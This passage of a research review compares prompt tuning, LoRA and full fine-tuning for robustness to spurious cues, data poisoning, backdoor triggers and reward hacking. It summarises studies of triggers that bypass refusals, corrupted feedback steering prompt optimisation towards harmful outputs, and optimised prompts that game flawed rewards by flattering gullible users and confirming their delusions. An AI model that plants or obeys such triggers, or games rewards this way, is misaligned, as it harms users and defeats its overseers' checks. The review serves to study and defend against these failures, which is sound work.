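| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With ordinary training, both restrictions made the worst group worse, while average test accuracy stayed above 93%. A network that can't fit everything gives up the smallest groups first, because they cost it the least. This is nearly the reverse of the label-noise results on BERT, where stopping early protected full fine-tuning. (On MultiNLI, a language dataset where words such as "never" are the cue, stopping early made almost no difference.)

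*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a LoRA update as a sum of gradients, one per example, and assumes that each gradient splits into a part for the task and a part for the shortcut. On Waterbirds, 4,555 images would at first push the model towards the background rule and 240 would push against it. Once the model fits the majority, their gradients shrink and the exceptions have more influence on the update. A model that stops training before then, or lacks the capacity to fit the exceptions, would keep relying on the background.

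That account doesn't depend on whether the original weights are frozen. If it is right, the small capacity that helps prompt tuning with label noise could be a disadvantage here. But the group DRO columns suggest that limited fitting isn't harmful as long as the training objective gives the minority groups enough weight.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

Lester and colleagues make the main argument for freezing, which is that a prompt can't alter the frozen model's general understanding of language, so it should have less scope to memorise particular words and spurious correlations. They tested this indirectly by training T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and evaluating it on six other question sets. They scored the answers using F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

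| Test set | Text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning beats full fine-tuning by an average of two points across the six new datasets, but without TextbookQA, full fine-tuning is ahead by 0.1 points. Results on paraphrase recognition were also mixed. Prompts trained on Quora questions and tested on news sentences beat full fine-tuning by 3.2 points of accuracy. With the training and test data swapped, they beat it by 0.5 points of accuracy but trailed it by 1.2 points of F1.

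There is some evidence that prompts transfer better to new domains than fully fine-tuned models do, but its dependence on one dataset weakens it. It provides little evidence about whether prompts rely less on misleading cues, because the test sets differ from SQuAD in topic, vocabulary and style all at once, and nobody identified a cue that the fully fine-tuned model had learned and the prompt had not.

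*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanism by which full fine-tuning could do worse on new data. The paper analyses a two-layer linear model. As an invented example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the classifier on top and b₁ and b₂ define the pretrained feature. Both b₁ and b₂ start at 1, so the feature is already right up to a factor of two. In all the training data, x₂ is zero.

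- A linear probe trains only v, starting from 0. It ends at v = 2, which gives the correct output everywhere, including for values of x₂ it never saw.
- Full fine-tuning trains v, b₁ and b₂ together. The gradient on b₂ is always zero, because x₂ is zero. With very small steps, training ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6, with b₂ still at 1. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on all the training data and wrong as soon as x₂ matters.

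Training changes the feature in the directions that the training data covers and leaves the other directions unchanged, so the changed and unchanged parts are no longer consistent with each other. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early doesn't help. In the example, v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets closer to 2.

"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on ten pairs of datasets, using image models that included CLIP. On test data like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probes 83%. On shifted data, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probes 66%. Full fine-tuning still did better on shifted data when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

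Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model beat full fine-tuning by 10 points on shifted data and by one point on familiar data. In the toy case, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so no error remains to distort the feature. The second stage can still change every weight, which suggests that permanent freezing isn't necessary as long as little error remains to change the features.

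A similar pattern appears with LoRA. In *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), CLIP averages 66.8% accuracy on nine image datasets before fine-tuning. After training on ImageNet, that average falls to 52.8% with full fine-tuning and 62.4% with a rank-32 LoRA. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning reaches 82.5% and LoRA reaches 81.3%.

Prompts work less well when the task is far from the pretraining data. *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that prompts at every layer were the best PEFT method for birds and flowers, which resemble the ImageNet photos used for pretraining. They did poorly on handwritten characters, sketches and traffic signs, where LoRA did better. This fits prompt tuning's weak results on aircraft in the label-noise experiments.

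A model can do well on shifted data and still use a misleading cue. *StarFT* (2025) examines CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet with a method designed for robustness. The method raises accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but the model still learns spurious correlations, much as it does with conventional fine-tuning.

Feature distortion doesn't obviously apply to Waterbirds, because it concerns directions that are missing from the training data. The Waterbirds training images show plenty of both birds and backgrounds, and training determines which of them the model uses.

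### Whether a cue overwrites the useful features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that full fine-tuning on Waterbirds did very little damage to the features that describe the bird, although such damage would be expected if freezing protects general features from a cue. They fully fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on their own version of the dataset, with the usual 95% correlation between label and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images with a plain grey background. When they left the minority groups out of training, so that the background predicted every label, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey images.

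The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as it could have without the cue, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by about four points on the two image sets.

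This works because the images are balanced. A linear layer trained on the original skewed data can pick out the background just as easily, and balancing the data requires someone to know what the cue is. On synthetic images that paired an easy digit with a hard photo of a car or truck, the network no longer represented the photo well when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

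 On these benchmarks the useful features survive full fine-tuning, so freezing has little left to protect.

### Prompt tuning on a frozen model can learn the cue

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on prompts in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*. They trained CoOp prompts on four versions of CLIP and on two similar models, BLIP and ALIGN, with all encoders frozen. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MetaShift, where cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors. The table compares worst-group accuracy before (zero-shot) and after prompt tuning.

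| Frozen model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | MetaShift, before | MetaShift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 23.9 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 49.1 | 62.7 | 32.2 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 69.6 | 28.9 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 78.1 | 32.2 | 84.6 | 81.5 |
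| BLIP | 15.1 | 45.5 | 64.5 | 28.9 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| ALIGN | 53.7 | 26.3 | 75.9 | 22.2 | 89.2 | 81.5 |

On CelebA, prompt tuning sharply lowered worst-group accuracy for all six models. With ViT-L/14, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 94.4% while worst-group accuracy fell by 59 points. The smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so a prompt could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy. Blond hair is also rare overall, so part of the drop may come from prompts learning to predict "blond" less often for everyone.

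Prompts have no reliable advantage over linear probes here either. With ViT-L/14, the probe had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (65.9%) and CelebA (28.3%). With ResNet-50, the probe did far worse than the prompt on all three datasets, but its average accuracy on MetaShift was only 71.6%, so it was probably badly tuned. Sharing context vectors across classes helps against random wrong labels because those labels produce conflicting updates, but thousands of photos that share a misleading cue update the vectors in the same direction.

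The frozen encoders clearly do represent hair colour, because Jiang and colleagues could fix most of the problem by reweighting the training images. Their method, DPT, first has the frozen model guess the cue from a description such as "a photo of a bird on water", and uses the guesses to sort images into groups. It then gives each group's images a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1 - \bar{p}_g)\right]$$

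where N_g is the number of images in the group, p̄_g is the average probability the model gives their correct labels, and η controls how much extra weight difficult groups receive. With η at zero and perfect sorting, each waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

With ViT-L/14, DPT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% on Waterbirds, 88.4% on CelebA and 93.8% on MetaShift. Results were similar when correct group labels replaced the model's guesses. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 94.4% to 89.7% because the model no longer used a cue that usually works. DPT also requires someone to name the cue in advance and a frozen model that can recognise it.

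### Few direct comparisons with full fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues did not fully fine-tune CLIP. They quote other papers' results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which can be roughly compared with the results for prompts on CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, ordinary training | 49.1 | 32.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 |
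| Prompt tuning, group DRO | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Full fine-tuning is ahead in both settings, although group DRO almost closes the gap on CelebA, so the table doesn't support the idea that prompts are safer. It also can't show that freezing caused the difference, because the two networks had different pretraining. Results for ordinary full fine-tuning also vary a lot between papers, from 60.0% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments to 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'.

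No published experiment seems to report worst-group accuracy for soft prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model. Recent work on language models mostly varies other factors. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods on tasks where a cue accompanied 10% or 90% of the examples. Stronger cues often reduced performance, and no method was best on every task. Because the study compared training objectives, it leaves open whether freezing the pretrained model matters. The same question is open for training that rewards a model for following a wrong hint.

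*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a LoRA on a frozen model can deliberately be made to favour a cue. The researchers split the LoRA into groups for different kinds of evidence, such as a film's plot and the look of its poster, and trained it partly on labels derived from the cue. Written instructions then raised or lowered each group's contribution. The small trainable part could select either kind of evidence even though the base model was frozen.

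### Biases that freezing preserves

A model can also learn to rely on a misleading cue during pretraining. Zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14 is not trained on Waterbirds, yet its accuracy there is only 43.2% on the worst group, compared with 84.0% on average. Presumably many of its pretraining photos showed ducks on water. On CelebA, the same model's worst-group accuracy is less than three points below its average. Prompt tuning often helped on Waterbirds and never on CelebA, perhaps because the Waterbirds training labels corrected some of an existing bias while the CelebA labels introduced a new one.

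Larger models have inherited biases too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision-language models without further training. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 80.5% of questions correctly on images without a misleading cue and 42.9% on images with one. A written prompt instructing it to describe possible spurious features and then ignore them raised accuracy on images with a cue to 58.1%, but lowered accuracy on the other images by about two points. Instructions can evidently change how a frozen model uses its features, but this one closed less than half the gap.

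A small update can remove more of an inherited bias when the frozen features also capture what the model should use instead. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people go by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on images whose texture and shape suggest different classes, and it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with their natural texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network from scratch on the same images raised it to 81.4%. A new last layer was enough on Waterbirds, where the frozen features already described the birds well, but most of the improvement on shape required changing the features.

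## Experiments with deliberately corrupted feedback and training data

On CelebA, it took thousands of photos with the same cue to mislead a prompt on a frozen model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can get a similar effect with far fewer examples by choosing which ones to change. Chosen errors don't partly cancel out the way random ones do, so prompt tuning's tolerance of random wrong labels is a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoning.

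### Why chosen errors add up

Suppose a drug company bribes raters to favour answers that name its pill. The raters compare 100 pairs of answers about headaches, and one answer in each pair names the pill. Honest raters would prefer the answer without it in 55 pairs. The table shows the effect of reversing ten of the 100 ratings.

| Ratings reversed | Prefer the answer without the pill | Prefer the answer with the pill |
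|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 |
| Ten at random | 54 on average | 46 on average |
| Ten chosen by the company | 45 | 55 |

Random reversals go both ways, so on average they move the result by only one vote, give or take about three. The company's reversals all favor the pill, so the pill wins. With 1,000 pairs and 100 reversals, the random variation shrinks to about one percentage point, while the bribed ratings still move the result by ten points.

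Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show that chosen errors also add up in the gradients of DPO, a common method for training language models on such comparisons. They analyse a simplified model with fixed features, in which training adjusts only one weight per feature. Let vᵢ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in pair i, and let β be a constant of the training method. Reversing the rating changes the pair's gradient by

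$$g_i^{\text{flip}} - g_i = \beta v_i$$

A reversal changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the current weights are, so its effect does not fade as the model becomes more confident. Ten reversals change the total gradient ten times as much as one does if their differences point the same way, but only about three times as much (√10) if the directions are unrelated. The features in this model never change, so freezing them evidently doesn't stop deliberately chosen errors from adding up, though the proof covers only this simple kind of model.

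Hidden triggers, also called backdoors, are an even harder problem. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until an input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, and then does what the attacker wants. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they can't counteract the examples that do. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo in which the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In the symmetric-noise experiments, by contrast, the large majority of correct labels accounted for much of the robustness.

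### Corrupted feedback with every weight frozen

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested poisoning in text prompt optimisation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) both answered the queries and rewrote its own instructions, starting from one line that told it to be a helpful assistant. Optimisation ran for 50 steps of ten queries each. In most runs, every query came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers then measured the share of 300 other HarmBench requests that received a harmful response.

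Their main measure is the highest rate at any step minus the rate at the start:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(\text{ASR}_1, \ldots, \text{ASR}_T) - \text{ASR}_0$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and T is the number of steps. Because of rounding, the last column can be 0.01 above or below the difference between the other two.

| Condition | Start | Highest | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, default helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
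| Harmful queries, a stricter helpfulness score | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Corrupted feedback | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Corrupted feedback, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Misleading text in the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Misleading text, marked off as untrusted | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Harmful queries without tampered feedback did not raise the harmful-response rate under the default score. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues suspected that the default helpfulness score also reflects safety. The harmful-response rate did rise under two scores that separate helpfulness or correctness from safety more cleanly.

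Corrupting the feedback did far more harm. A second optimiser, built on a different principle, gave nearly the same result (a rise of 0.45). The attacker controlled the whole score in these runs, so they do not test what a few dishonest ratings can do. The attack through misleading text needs no access to the score. Combined with the correctness score, it also raised the rate by 0.48. It raised the rate by 0.10 when only 10% of the queries came from HarmBench and most of the rest were ordinary requests.

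Marking where each query begins and ends, so that the optimiser can tell untrusted text from real feedback, reduced the rise from 0.23 to 0.07. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without an attack.

The measure is biased upwards because it takes the worst of 50 noisy results. If the true rate stayed at 7% and each measurement varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of 50 independent measurements would average about 10.4%, a "rise" of 0.03 from chance alone. A good part of the remaining 0.07 could be such noise, but the 0.48 could not. The bias also makes the result for harmful queries under the default score more convincing, because even the worst step was better than the start.

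The researchers chose the maximum because a user might stop the optimiser at any step. But many users would keep the prompt with the best score, as Agrawal and colleagues' procedure does, and that prompt may not be the most harmful. A second measure, the share of steps at which the harmful-response rate rose, was 44% for the misleading-text attack both with and without the marking. This result doesn't support the improvement, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the measure ignores the size of each change. Each condition was run only once, and all but one used GPT-4.1.

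Freezing the weights did not protect the system. The frozen model was good at following instructions, including the bad ones that corrupted feedback put in its prompt. The experiment shows that text prompts are vulnerable, but not whether they are more or less vulnerable than weights, because nobody trained a model's weights on the same feedback. Harmful changes are much easier to spot in a text prompt than in weights, which is a practical advantage. The most harmful prompt contained an explicit instruction to ignore the model's safety rules, which anyone who read it would notice.

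### LoRA and full fine-tuning on poisoned data

The closest evidence for ranking tuning methods by robustness compares full fine-tuning with LoRA. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained BERT-large on six two-class language tasks, with five runs per setting. LoRA resisted attacks that plant hidden triggers better than full fine-tuning did, but it lost more accuracy under attacks meant to degrade the model's performance in general.

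When the test sentences contained a trigger, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on film reviews (SST-2) and pairs of Quora questions (QQP), and about the same on judging grammar (CoLA). With four other kinds of trigger, LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning by 10.2, 6.2, 1.8 and 0.6 points. The 1.8-point lead means little because both methods scored just over 50%, about what a model would get by always giving the attacker's label.

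The advantage was also small on a model that generates text. Liang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned, using three kinds of trigger meant to bypass its refusals. The triggers worked in 87% to 93% of cases after full fine-tuning and in 85% to 89% after LoRA, a difference of two to six points that offers little protection.

Low capacity plausibly explains LoRA's lead. The model has to learn the trigger as well as the ordinary task, and a low-rank update leaves less room for both. When Liang and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 512, higher ranks resisted triggers less well. But they used a learning rate ten times lower for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning than for low-rank LoRA, so rank may not be the only cause. *Poison with Style* (2026) also found that triggers in a code-writing model worked more often as the LoRA rank rose from 4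 to 32.

Some of the protection from training fewer parameters may come from learning less. In *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a defence against poisoned data, fully fine-tuned models were more susceptible to triggers than LoRA models, but their accuracy on clean inputs was also 6.3 points higher on average.

Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random in their tests of general degradation, so the tests measured label noise and are less relevant to an attacker than they sound. Their result seems to contradict that of Kim and colleagues, who found that LoRA did better. Training time probably explains much of the difference. LoRA's advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiments appeared mostly late in a long run, whereas Liang and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps of eight examples, which is less than one pass through QQP or QNLI, a question-answering task. Full fine-tuning therefore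 had little chance to memorise wrong labels on these two datasets, which were among those where LoRA did worst.

In these experiments, the ranking differs between hidden triggers and general degradation, but it is unclear what would happen if an attacker chose errors to make a model worse overall. Much of the other research on poisoning doesn't help, because it tests only one training method. For example, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) used only LoRA and leaves open whether full fine-tuning would give the same results, although it describes a large difference as unlikely.

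There is less direct evidence on soft prompts. *Last One Standing* (2023) trained soft prompts and LoRA on poisoned data with GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model whose weights stayed frozen. For both methods, triggers worked more often as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 75%, so a soft prompt can learn a hidden trigger. This result is compatible with the finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters, since a larger share of the same dataset contains more poisoned examples. The experiment compared soft prompts with examples placed in the prompt, not with full fine-tuning, and there seems to be no published comparison of soft prompts and full fine-tuning on newly poisoned data.

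### Triggers already in the frozen weights

Freezing is a clear disadvantage when the pretrained model is poisoned. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) took models that already contained a hidden trigger and trained them on clean data. The table shows how often (in per cent) three kinds of trigger still worked on BERT after training on SST-2.

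| Kind of trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 |
| Fixed sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 |
| Sentence structure | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 |

Full fine-tuning weakened the triggers because it changed the weights that stored them. Prompt tuning and LoRA left those weights unchanged, and training on clean data, which contained no triggers, did not teach the added parameters to counteract them. The gap was much wider on LLaMA, where the fixed-sentence trigger worked in 14% of cases after full fine-tuning and in nearly all cases after prompt tuning or LoRA. Someone who trusts the model but doubts the data might therefore prefer LoRA, while someone with clean data and a model from an unknown source would have reason to prefer full fine-tuning.

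The persistence of these triggers also makes them easier to detect. Zhao, Gan and colleagues trained a small set of parameters in a copy of the poisoned model, using randomly assigned labels. The copy's predictions then had low confidence for ordinary sentences but still had very high confidence for sentences containing the trigger, so they could reject any input that produced unusually high confidence. For prompt tuning on BERT, this reduced the success rate of the rare-word trigger from 98.78% to 7.77% and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

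Full fine-tuning does not reliably disable triggers either. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports that triggers still worked in at least 98% of cases on CoLA after full fine-tuning, for each of BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. On SST-2 and a set of customer reviews, full fine-tuning usually did better than LoRA. Several of the BERT results are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so those results should not count as an independent replication.

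Luong and Chen argue that low rank isn't the main reason LoRA leaves triggers in place. They found that its updates are far weaker than the pretrained weights, as measured by the largest singular value, the most a matrix can stretch a vector. When they scaled up a finished LoRA update on LLaMA, the trigger kept working up to a certain strength and then failed abruptly. A very large scaling factor also reduced clean accuracy.

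RoRA randomly drops some of the frozen weights' contribution during training, so that the LoRA update has to learn more of the task. It also discourages the update from following the main directions of the frozen weights, and scales it up to a comparable strength after training. On BERT with SST-2, the rare-word trigger worked in 7.48% of cases, compared with 99.70% for ordinary LoRA, at about the same clean accuracy. The frozen pretrained weights still contained the trigger. RoRA was less successful on CoLA, where the fixed-sentence trigger still worked in 60% of cases on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

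## Optimising against a flawed score: prompts compared with weight updates

Training can be misled without an attacker, because most scores have flaws and optimisation tends to exploit them. Suppose a language model grades essays and gives an extra point to any essay containing the word "therefore". In ordinary use, this flaw affects a few marks and hardly anyone notices. But if a program rewrites the essay instructions a hundred times and keeps the version whose essays get the highest marks, that version will probably include an instruction to use "therefore".

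Text prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning on a model's weights both search in this way. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared them on rewards with known flaws. Reward hacking occurred even when the weights were frozen. The main difference was that the hack then usually appeared in the prompt in plain English, where a person could read and delete it.

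### How a reward becomes an instruction

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, the text prompt optimiser described earlier. A frozen model, which they call the executor, does the task. A second language model, the optimiser, receives the executor's answers and their rewards, and rewrites the executor's system prompt, the instructions given before every task.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) filters its pool of prompts by Pareto dominance and sometimes merges two prompts instead of rewriting one, according to the blog post *GEPA is Better Than You Think*. The filter drops a prompt only if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one, so a prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it does unusually well on a few examples.

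An optimiser that rewrites the prompt turns a flaw in the score into an instruction. Suppose four users think their neighbour's router is reading their thoughts, and the executor tells all of them that this is impossible. The reward is 1 for the two users who normally check advice with a professional and 0 for the two who follow advice without question. A capable language model can notice this difference between the users and write it into the prompt as a rule.

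Gradient descent could learn the same distinction through many small changes to the weights, but it would not describe the distinction in words. GEPA makes fewer, larger changes to the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues report that even one such rewrite usually gives a large improvement.

### Three rewards with a built-in flaw

The researchers built three environments, each with a reward that a model could exploit.

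| Environment | Task | What the reward wrongly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticise the result | Claiming that the chain has no flaws |

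Hinted MMLU rewards the hinted answer when a question has a hint and the correct answer when it doesn't. If each rewarded answer counts as one point, a model that answers every question correctly gets 50% of the possible reward. A model that follows every hint and answers the other questions correctly gets 100% of the reward but has 50% true accuracy. The hint is a spurious cue like the background in Waterbirds, but Waterbirds has 240 images that contradict the cue, whereas Hinted MMLU always rewards following the hint.

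In the Targeted Sycophancy environment, the executor is given "memories" of each user's past conversations. Some users have acted on AI advice without checking it, and others are sceptical. The reward favours confirming false beliefs only when the user is trusting, so the highest-scoring strategy is to work out how gullible someone is before answering. The environment is meant to imitate what might happen when companies train chatbots on user feedback.

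In Word Chain, a chain might go from "rock" to "roll" to "dice", through "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". A language model grades the links, but it also reads the executor's criticism of its own work. The executor can cause the grader to reject a weak link by pointing it out, so the reward favours false confidence. This flaw would be easy to introduce by accident, since passing the whole response to the grader is enough to cause it.

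### Reading the prompt or reading the reasoning

A common way to look for reward hacking after reinforcement learning is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Biddulph and Carroll compared this with reading an optimised prompt. They checked whether the prompt produced by GEPA described the hack, and whether the chain of thought of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it. They compared the two across a range of hacking rates, since there is little hacking to disclose when a model rarely hacks.

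In all three environments, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

The difference is clearest in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt sorted users into sceptics and believers, listed signs of each, and gave the executor opposite positions to take. The executor would tell a sceptic who suspected that their tiles were tracking them that there was no scientific evidence for it, but tell a believer with similar fears that industrial surveillance was a documented fact. With reinforcement learning, the chain of thought only sometimes included an acknowledgement that the belief was false, and very rarely any mention that the answer depended on how trusting the user was.

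The choice of environments favours prompts in this comparison, because the researchers deliberately picked hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them first. Cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning, which tends to show in the chain of thought, so reading the prompt might offer a much smaller advantage there.

Even so, optimised prompts have one advantage in any environment. Each is a single document that applies to every task, and someone can read all of it before the system goes into use. A chain of thought covers only one task, so a monitor can detect a strategy only when a task triggers it.

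### Deleting the hack

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model remove only the exploitative instructions from the optimised prompts, which they call sanitising. The proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the model hacked less often. In Targeted Sycophancy, sanitising stopped the hacking.

The true reward can rise because an optimised prompt usually mixes exploits with useful advice, such as how to structure an answer. The method also shows which legitimate behaviour the reward encourages. In Targeted Sycophancy, prompts often included an instruction to refer sceptical users to a mental health professional, which matches the reward function's requirement that the reply suggest talking to a human.

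Long prompts can hide an exploit among irrelevant rules about tone and formatting, so the researchers developed a way to cut any text that doesn't contribute to the reward. In their example, the shortened prompt contains little except the test for gullibility and the two opposite responses. After they also removed the exploit, the remaining advice was to explain that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and suggest therapy.

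A developer cannot edit trained weights the way they can edit a prompt. They can go back to an earlier version of the model, but that discards the legitimate improvements as well. *Steering RL Training* reports that a Qwen model learned to hack its reward within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, and hacked 79% of the time in evaluation. The paper tests other remedies that act during training, including penalising answers that a monitor flags as hacks and leaving those answers out of the weight updates.

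Another of its remedies, inoculation prompting, is closer to sanitising. The researchers add a prompt that encourages hacking during training, then remove it when they use the model. Both methods are meant to keep the bad behaviour tied to text that can be deleted. But inoculation also changes the weights, so deleting the text doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears.

Prompt optimisation can also help someone who plans to train the weights anyway. They could run GEPA on the reward first, check the resulting prompt for exploits, and repair the reward before training. For Word Chain, this would mean removing the self-criticism before passing the chain to the grader.

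### What a readable prompt can miss

An optimised prompt only has to describe changes from the starting model's behaviour, so it may not mention a hack that the model already performs. This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment of each phrase, but the executor often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA had no need to add the hack to the prompt. The hack appeared in the optimised prompts only after the researchers demanded a list of reasons why each phrase might be invalid.

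Freezing has the same weakness with inherited cues and hidden triggers, which also survive in the pretrained model.

Some hacking also remained after sanitising in a few cases, because harmless-looking text can still cause it. In the hinted questions, some hints were fake programs that appeared to check for a particular answer. A prompt describing the executor as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script made it copy that answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers can also cause hacking without any instruction to hack.

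Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could catch most of these leftovers, since each run produces just one prompt and the odd parts stand out. That seems plausible for their environments, where the researchers knew the exploit, but it would be harder with an unknown flaw. For example, an instruction to sound confident about word chains could pass for ordinary style advice.

### Whether prompts exploit a score less than weights do

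In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt reached the reward that reinforcement learning obtained. This is not evidence of robustness, because a method that is worse at raising the score may exploit the score's flaws less but also learn less of the real task. Similarly, wrong labels do little harm to a method that learns little from any labels.

Part of the gap arose because GEPA's search missed strategies that a prompt could have expressed. When the researchers showed GEPA some answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, the prompts improved, even without that model's chain of thought. Other strategies may be hard to put into words at all.

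On ordinary tasks, the ranking of the two methods varies. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA can outperform reinforcement learning with far fewer attempts at the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a later framework paper, collects some contrary results. Chang and Chen (2026) found that a simpler prompt search was competitive and that GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, did better on some tasks. Liu and others (2026) found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that leave the weights unchanged.

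Wahi points out that the 25-fold gap often cited from the study by Liu and others comes from a single example about social-media engagement. That makes it limited evidence that frozen models are safer. The methods also differ in more than what they freeze. GEPA's optimiser can read written feedback and explain why an answer failed, while GRPO mostly receives a number, so either method could find a given loophole first for reasons unrelated to freezing.

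### A case from production

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built flaws into their environments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompts exploiting unintended flaws in commercial use. Wahi ran automatic prompt optimisation for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality, with language models as the judges. All the models came from one proprietary family.

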